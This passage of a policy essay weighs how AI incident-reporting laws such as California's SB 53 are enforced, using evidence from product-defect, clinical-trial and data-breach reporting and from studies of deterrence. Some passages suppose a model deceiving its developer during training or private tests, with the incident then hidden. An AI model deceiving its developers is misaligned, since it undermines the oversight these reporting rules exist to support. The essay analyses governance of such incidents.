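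Europe's vaguer definition also leaves doubt about which incidents are covered. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. They think legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, as it may have been with RubyGems.

### The Midas Project's allegations

Enforcement, the last step, has hardly any track record. The best evidence comes from accusations by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, that OpenAI broke SB 53. The accusations concern the company's safety assessments and published commitments, not incident reports.

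The first came in February 2026, after the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that the company had apparently not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

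In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times during the year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company had promised to assign each new model a tier in every category but had not done so for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under a different internal framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework does not assess loss of control.

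The framework and the model assessments in these cases were public, so nobody had to discover anything hidden. Any violation was almost certain to leave a trace, be attributed to the developer and be noticed. But nearly ten months after the first allegation, no fine under SB 53 has been reported. The February case is weak evidence of lax enforcement, since it depended on an ambiguous sentence and investigators may still be working on it. The missing risk tiers look easier to prove, so the state's response to them will be better evidence of how strictly it enforces the law.

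California moved faster over the Hugging Face attack, suing OpenAI less than four months after the company's first disclosure. Its complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. So a developer can't assume it is safe whenever an incident falls outside the reporting triggers. But a state needs more than silence to win a case about misleading statements. This case also followed a public attack on a well-known company, so it is weak evidence of how the state would treat a less public incident.

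### What corporate fraud suggests

Corporate fraud provides a rough base rate for how often hidden incidents are discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that only about a third of frauds at large listed US companies are discovered in normal times.

Dyck and his co-authors inferred the hidden share of frauds from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, along with investors and journalists, examined the companies unusually closely. Dyck and his co-authors compared the frauds that then came out at former Andersen clients with those that came out at other companies. For example, if investigators had found old frauds at 3% of the Andersen clients and 1% of the others, and the two groups had been equally dishonest,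 normal scrutiny would have caught only a third of what closer scrutiny caught. Closer scrutiny must have missed some frauds too, so a third would be an upper limit on the share that normal scrutiny detects.

The main weakness is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If they were more dishonest, some of the extra frauds came from worse behaviour, and more than a third of frauds were normally detected. The study's own tests found little sign of this.

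A third happens to be close to the 30% chance of discovery in the earlier example. False accounts tend to collapse eventually because the company has to find the missing cash. A company that hides a model's deceptive behavior in training has no missing cash to find, and may only need to say nothing. Listed companies also publish accounts that auditors and short sellers examine, whereas normally only a developer's own staff can read its training logs. A third is therefore probably much too high for incidents inside a laboratory, though it may be too low for an attack on a technology company, since the victim will be looking for the culprit.

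The fraud estimate also covers only the chance of discovery. If the later steps had the same odds as in the first example, a one-third chance of discovery would mean a less than 7% chance of a fine.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have long argued that a greater chance of being caught deters more than a harsher punishment. Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that this is right for individuals. He added that the chance of punishment depends on several others, including the chances of arrest, prosecution and conviction, and that the evidence is strongest for arrest. Putting more police in places with a lot of crime tends to reduce it, while making long prison sentences longer does little to deter it. One study he discusses found that offending by young people in Florida barely fell when they turned 18 and began to face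 much harsher adult sentences.

For an AI company, the equivalent of being arrested is having an incident discovered and traced to it. If Nagin's conclusion applies here, spending on logs, inspections and whistleblowers would deter more than raising maximum fines.

There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this research to fines for AI developers. A longer sentence adds years far in the future, which many offenders give little thought, while a larger fine is due at the same time as a smaller one. A large AI developer also has a legal department to tell it the maximum penalty, unlike teenagers who steal cars. And most sentences in these studies were already severe, so making them harsher may have added little deterrence. Raising a fine equal to six and a half minutes of revenue could have more effect.

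*What Works?* (2016), a meta-analysis of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found little consistent evidence that new laws or punishments work by themselves. Combinations of measures had the clearest deterrent effect, and the researchers thought regular inspections, together with education and cooperation, could help considerably. The studies covered many kinds of misconduct, from pollution to unsafe workplaces, and measured it in different ways. Many of the fines were also small, so the weak results for punishment don't show that a very large fine would fail. They give more reason to doubt that raising the maximum fine would work without other changes.

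### Whether to spend on detection or raise the fine

The reporting condition is also a reason to favour detection, because discovery costs a company K whether or not the state fines it. The table shows how much each change adds to the average cost of silence, starting from the first example's 30% chance of discovery and 6% chance of a fine, with K at $15.6 million.

| Change | Added cost if the fine is $1 million | Added cost if the fine is $160 million |
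|---|---|---|
| Double the fine | $0.06 million | $9.6 million |
| Double coverage, from 50% to 100% | $0.06 million | $9.6 million |
| Double the chance of discovery, from 30% to 60% | $4.7 million | $14.3 million |

With a $1 million fine, silence costs the company about $4.7 million on average before any change. Doubling the chance of discovery adds almost eighty times as much to that cost as doubling the fine, but brings it only to $9.5 million, so the company would still stay silent if reporting cost the full $15.6 million. With a $160 million fine, silence costs $14.3 million on average before any change, and any one of the three changes would make reporting cheaper.

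Governments may not be able to double the chance of discovery, particularly for events that only a few engineers see. GovAI's proposals to preserve data and make agents traceable would help uncover attacks on outsiders, and the independent investigations it calls for would give regulators more evidence after a serious attack. Inspectors with access to internal logs could do more to uncover deception in the laboratory, but a state would have to hire people who understand those logs and could earn far more at the companies they inspect. Raising a maximum fine costs a legislature almost nothing by comparison, so it is easier to pass, even where it has the least effect.

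## What happened under other reporting duties when fines were large, small or never imposed

AI reporting laws are too new to show how companies respond to a fine of a given size. Older reporting duties offer some evidence, although legislators rarely changed a fine without changing something else.

### Dangerous products

A company that makes, imports or sells consumer goods in the United States must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when it learns of a defect that could seriously hurt people. The company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that such a defect exists, according to JD Supra's *CPSC Civil Penalty Trend Continues*. Companies often learn of a defect before the CPSC does because customers complain to them directly.

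Until 2008 the maximum CPSC fine was $8,000 per violation and $1.825 million for a related series of violations. Congress raised these limits to $100,000 and $15 million, effective 14 August 2009 (CPSC, *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts*). From 2002 to 2007, the agency's fines for late reports averaged $452,000, well below even the old limit for a related series.

Elliot Kaye, then the agency's chairman, argued for higher fines in a 2016 statement with a fellow commissioner. He worried that companies saw the fines as a cost of doing business, and that some would wait until the selling season ended to report a defect, then pay the fine.

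A company that delays in this way can profit even if the agency always catches it, because it keeps the money it made in the meantime. Suppose reporting on time would cost a company $20 million in sales, while reporting after the season would cost it only the fine. Delay would be profitable under both the old cap and the new $15 million cap. An AI developer could make the same calculation about an incident it discovers a month before a launch. California's fine does not grow with each day of delay, so if one late report counts as one violation, the developer profits from waiting whenever the delay is worth more than $1 million and causes it no other losses.

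The higher cap does not seem to have produced many more reports. Kaye put the number at roughly 500 to 600 a year and about 5,300 over ten years, and the new cap applied for about seven of those years. If companies filed 550 reports a year in those seven, they filed about 480 a year in the previous three, so reports rose by about 15% after the cap increased eightfold. The 2008 law also tightened limits on lead in children's products, required more testing and created a public database of complaints, so even that rise may have had little to do with fines. Companies may also have reported sooner, which these counts don't measure.

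Companies also waited several years to see the new cap used, because most settlements from 2009 to 2013 were for conduct that came before the law and was still subject to the old limit. Over the ten years, the agency reached 120 settlements, about one for every 44 reports. Almost 40% of those settlements were for selling children's clothes with dangerous drawstrings, often for small sums. These figures don't give the odds of being caught, because a company that never reported a defect and was never caught appears in neither count.

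Hewlett-Packard settled for $450,000 in 2012 over a delay that came before the new cap, according to Kelley Drye's *Buckle Up! Course Set for Higher CPSC Civil Penalties* (2012). Later fines were much larger. In 2018 Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, paid $27.25 million. Public Citizen's *CPSIA at 10* calls that fine a record, and Arnold & Porter (2018) present it as the latest sign of a five-year rise. In 2023 the exercise company Peloton paid about $19 million, mostly for failing to promptly report injuries from a treadmill.

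| Company | Fine | Annual revenue, approximate | Fine as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard, 2012 | $450,000 | $127 billion | 0.0004% |
| Polaris, 2018 | $27.25 million | $5.4 billion | 0.5% |
| Peloton, 2023 | $19 million | $3.6 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $81 billion (October 2026 run rate) | 0.001% |

A fine of 0.5% of Anthropic's run rate would be about $400 million. Even in product safety, a fixed cap on fines reaches 0.5% of revenue only for companies of moderate size. Kaye called $15 million "merely a rounding error" for many of the billion-dollar corporations his agency dealt with, and noted that the Senate had once considered a $100 million limit.

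Some companies also hid defects after the cap rose. Gree, a Chinese appliance maker, learned in 2012 that its dehumidifiers were catching fire and waited months to report it. It paid a civil fine of $15.45 million in 2016. In 2021 it agreed to pay $91 million in a criminal case, and two executives of its US distributor later received prison sentences of more than three years. The threat of a $15 million fine evidently did not deter Gree, but one case can't show how many other companies the threat deterred.

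The product safety record is also relevant to confidentiality, which all three state AI laws promise. In 1981, Congress barred the CPSC from disclosing most of what companies report. Industry lobbyists had argued that secrecy would encourage reporting, but Kaye, who wanted Congress to repeal the rule, notes that reports fell by 20% the next year. The drop is a reason to doubt that confidentiality alone brings in reports. It is only weak evidence that secrecy discourages companies from reporting, because the country was in recession and the Reagan administration was cutting the agency's budget.

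### Clinical trial results

A fine for each day of delay should discourage a company from waiting until the season is over to report. US law sets such a fine for unreported clinical trials, but nobody has ever paid it.

The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually a company or a university, must post its results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of last measuring the main outcome. Congress created this duty in 2007 for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage, and rules that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials it covers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can currently fine a sponsor up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*.

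*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials in the register whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of the trials, and on time or late for 63.8%. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. Strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion in fines, but the researchers found no record of the FDA collecting any.

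Reporting has improved only a little since then. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the duty, so sponsors had reported results for about 70%, up from 64% in the earlier study. The two studies chose their trials differently, which may explain part of the increase. There is no equally recent figure for punctuality. *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cited estimates that about 60% of trials still missed the deadline.

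The FDA has enforced clinical trial reporting only with letters. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table lists eight formal notices and no fines. When a campaign group petitioned the agency to impose fines, it refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*). The FDA has continued to send letters, including to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

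The daily fine is also a much weaker deterrent than its size suggests. The FDA says a sponsor may face fines if it fails to correct the problem within 30 days of a formal notice, and the agency normally sends a preliminary notice first. A sponsor can therefore ignore the deadline, wait for a letter and then file the results without paying anything. Raising the fine to $1 million a day would not change that. Trade groups asked California for a similar correction period in SB 53, and the trial register is good evidence that the Legislature was right to refuse.

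Most sponsors report quickly once they receive a notice. Ramachandran and colleagues used a freedom of information request to obtain every preliminary notice sent up to April 2021. Of the 57 recipients with missing results, more than 90% had reported them by August 2021, and the median sponsor took about three weeks. Acceleron, a drug company, ignored its preliminary notice in July 2020 but reported within a month of receiving the first formal notice in April 2021.

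The study had no comparison group, so some sponsors might have reported anyway. But Craven (2021), in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*, quotes Ramachandran as seeing no "rhyme or reason" in the FDA's choice of targets, which makes it less likely that the agency picked only easy targets. Three weeks is also a short time for trials that were often years overdue. The most likely explanation is that a letter turns a remote chance of a fine into a serious one.

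A letter may also simply remind sponsors of their duty. Lawyers who advise sponsors told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that some sponsors don't know about the duty and others forget it. Wicks and Clissold likewise blame staff turnover and unclear responsibilities more often than bad intentions. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, instead accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. DeVito and colleagues' study offers some support for both views. Sponsors with many trials reported far more reliably than those with few, which suggests that a good compliance department matters. Companies also met the deadline more often than other sponsors, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported, possibly because the companies were deliberately withholding results or had gone out of business.

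The legal duty to post trial results seems to have had a large effect even without fines. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at completed trials of a class of diabetes drugs. Sponsors posted results for 110 of the 124 trials under the duty (89%) and 177 of the other 687 (26%). The groups probably differed in other ways, such as trial size and phase, so the duty may not explain the whole gap.

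The change was greatest for trials that supported new drug approvals. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the 2007 law's requirements, and for all 41 that they covered. A company seeking approval depends on the FDA's decision and must also certify that it has complied with the register's rules. Knowingly certifying this falsely is a crime, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* explains. AI developers don't need a state's approval to release a model, so California has no comparable leverage over them.

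### Data breach notices in Europe

The GDPR introduced a duty to report breaches of personal data and large fines on the same day, 25 May 2018. Before then, most British organisations could choose whether to report them, and the maximum fine for any data protection failure was £500,000. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, received about 3,300 breach reports in the year from April 2017 and about 14,000 between 25 May 2018 and 1 May 2019. In Ireland, valid breach notices rose by 70%, from 2,795 in 2017 to 4,740 in 2018.

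These increases combine the effects of a new duty, a larger fine and months of publicity. Dutch figures help separate the effect of the duty from the other two, because the Netherlands had required breach notices since January 2016, with fines normally capped at €820,000. Dutch organisations sent fewer than 6,000 notices in 2016, about 10,000 in 2017 and nearly 21,000 in 2018. If notices had grown as fast in 2018 as in 2017, there would have been about 17,000. The GDPR's larger fine and publicity therefore added perhaps a fifth to the number of notices where organisations already had to report.

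Differences between countries also suggest that the maximum fine was not the main influence on reporting. The law firm DLA Piper counted about 15,400 notices in the Netherlands in the first eight months but only about 600 in Italy, which had the same maximum fine and has more than three times as many people. Dutch organisations had two years' more practice at reporting and probably expected their regulator to pay attention.

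Some of the new notices were unnecessary. In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, Britain's deputy information commissioner, said his office was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. About a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to his staff, that they didn't need to report. He said some organisations were reporting everything, either to be transparent or to protect themselves. By the following May, the office had closed more than 12,000 cases. The organisation had to act in only about 17.5% of them, and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine.

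A report that needs no action isn't necessarily useless, since the organisation may already have fixed the problem. The office saw the numbers as a sign that businesses were taking the law seriously. Still, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notices to regulators only for breaches likely to pose a high risk.

Counts of notices can't show how many organisations still hide serious breaches. Uber, for example, learned in November 2016 that hackers had taken data on 57 million customers and drivers, and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €600,000 for reporting it late, under rules that predated the GDPR. Uber also settled with all fifty US states and the District of Columbia for $148 million, and a jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal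 investigation.

Uber's American settlement was more than 200 times its Dutch fine, and two and a half times the $59 million that California, New York and Illinois might collect for one hidden AI incident if a court accepted nine violations in each state. A developer that looks only at the caps in the AI acts could badly underestimate what it would pay. But the settlement depended on dozens of attorneys general acting together over a breach that affected residents of every state, and most hidden AI incidents would give them less reason to act together.

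### When a small fine becomes a price

A fine too small to deter could lead to more violations if people come to see it as the price of doing something they would otherwise have felt obliged to avoid. The best-known evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini.

"A Fine Is a Price" reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and when they were late a teacher had to stay. After researchers had counted late parents for four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, a little under $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres rose over the next few weeks to roughly double their earlier level, with no such rise at the four centres that had no fine. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17,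 but parents kept coming late.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy. The second is that parents had not known what a centre would do if they were often late, and might have feared that it would expel the child. They inferred from the small fine that the worst consequence was mild.

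The experiment tested the fine at only six day-care centres in one city. The fine was small compared with the roughly 1,400 shekels parents paid each month for day care, or the 75 shekels for a parking ticket. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness, so their result is not an argument against fines in general.

Other small charges have worked. Ireland introduced a 15-cent levy on plastic bags in 2002, and shoppers cut their use by about 90%. Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues found in 2012 that customers of a video rental chain were more likely to return their next film on time after paying a late fee, though the effect faded. Neither charge replaced a personal obligation to someone who had to wait.

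In an experiment by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (1999), people playing factory managers reacted as the parents did. They had to decide whether to keep an agreement to limit pollution. Those who faced a weak penalty cooperated less than those who faced none, and were more likely to treat the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. The participants were not spending real companies' money or answering to real regulators, so the experiment shows only that the effect is possible in a business setting. The product companies that waited until the season was over also treated a fine as a price, but nobody knows whether they would have reported sooner if there had been no fine.

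The explanation based on information applies more easily to AI. A frontier developer's lawyers can read in SB 53 that the fine for a missed report is at most $1 million, which may reassure a company that had feared something worse. The explanation based on obligation is harder to apply. Parents already had a duty to come on time before they could be fined, but California created the duty to report and the fine together, so nobody can compare how developers behave under the duty with and without the fine.

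A public penalty also differs from a charge on a monthly bill. The parents paid privately, and nobody thought worse of them. If California publicly fined a developer for hiding an incident, the developer's reputation would also suffer because of the concealment. A quiet settlement with no admission would be much more like the parents' charge.

### Which duties most resemble AI reporting

None of these duties matches AI incident reporting closely, and each differs from it in a way that affects how far its lessons apply.

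| Duty | Who must report | Can outsiders tell that a report is missing? | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products | Thousands of companies | Often, after people are hurt | High, because of recalls and lawsuits |
| Clinical trial results | Thousands of companies and universities | Yes, from a public register | Low, unless the results are bad |
| Personal data breaches | Almost every organisation | Sometimes, if stolen data turns up | Varies widely |
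| Frontier AI incidents | A handful of developers | Often for attacks on outsiders, rarely for incidents inside a lab | Unmeasured, possibly very high |

Of the other reporting duties, the duty to report product defects is the closest match to AI incident reporting in what a company could lose when the problem becomes known. Like an AI developer, a manufacturer learns of the danger first and may have to suspend sales of a valuable product. Experience with product defects suggests that raising a fixed cap on fines increases what companies pay without clearly increasing how often they report. But a defective treadmill keeps injuring people until someone notices, so a manufacturer that doesn't report can usually expect only to delay discovery. A developer whose model deceived it in a private test might avoid discovery altogether.

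AI regulators have the advantage of overseeing few companies. The CPSC had 539 employees in 2021 to oversee thousands of types of product, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2022). A state could write to every large frontier developer each quarter and ask whether it had anything to report. The FDA's letters worked partly because the agency could name the missing report, which a state usually couldn't do. Even so, a written question would make it harder for a company to forget the duty or leave it to a junior employee, and a false answer about catastrophic risk could be a separate violation of SB 53.

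Breach notices are a reasonable guide to attacks on outside companies, where victims may detect the intrusion themselves. But they don't reliably predict over-reporting in AI, because the organisations that sent regulators so many notices mostly risked little by sending one.

For incidents that only a developer can see, the best comparison may be drug trials before the 2007 law, when a company could often withhold a bad result without outsiders noticing. In the study of psychiatric and neurological drugs, companies had published all 72 of the successful trials from that period. Of the 29 others, they left 10 unpublished and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. Companies published all six of the unsuccessful trials covered by the law, though six is a small number and scientific journals were also demanding registration by then. But registration requires a sponsor to list a trial around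 the time it starts, before anyone knows the result, so outsiders can see when a result is missing. A similar rule for AI would make developers list their major safety tests in advance. A regulator would then know which results to ask for, although the list itself would not reveal what happened in a test.
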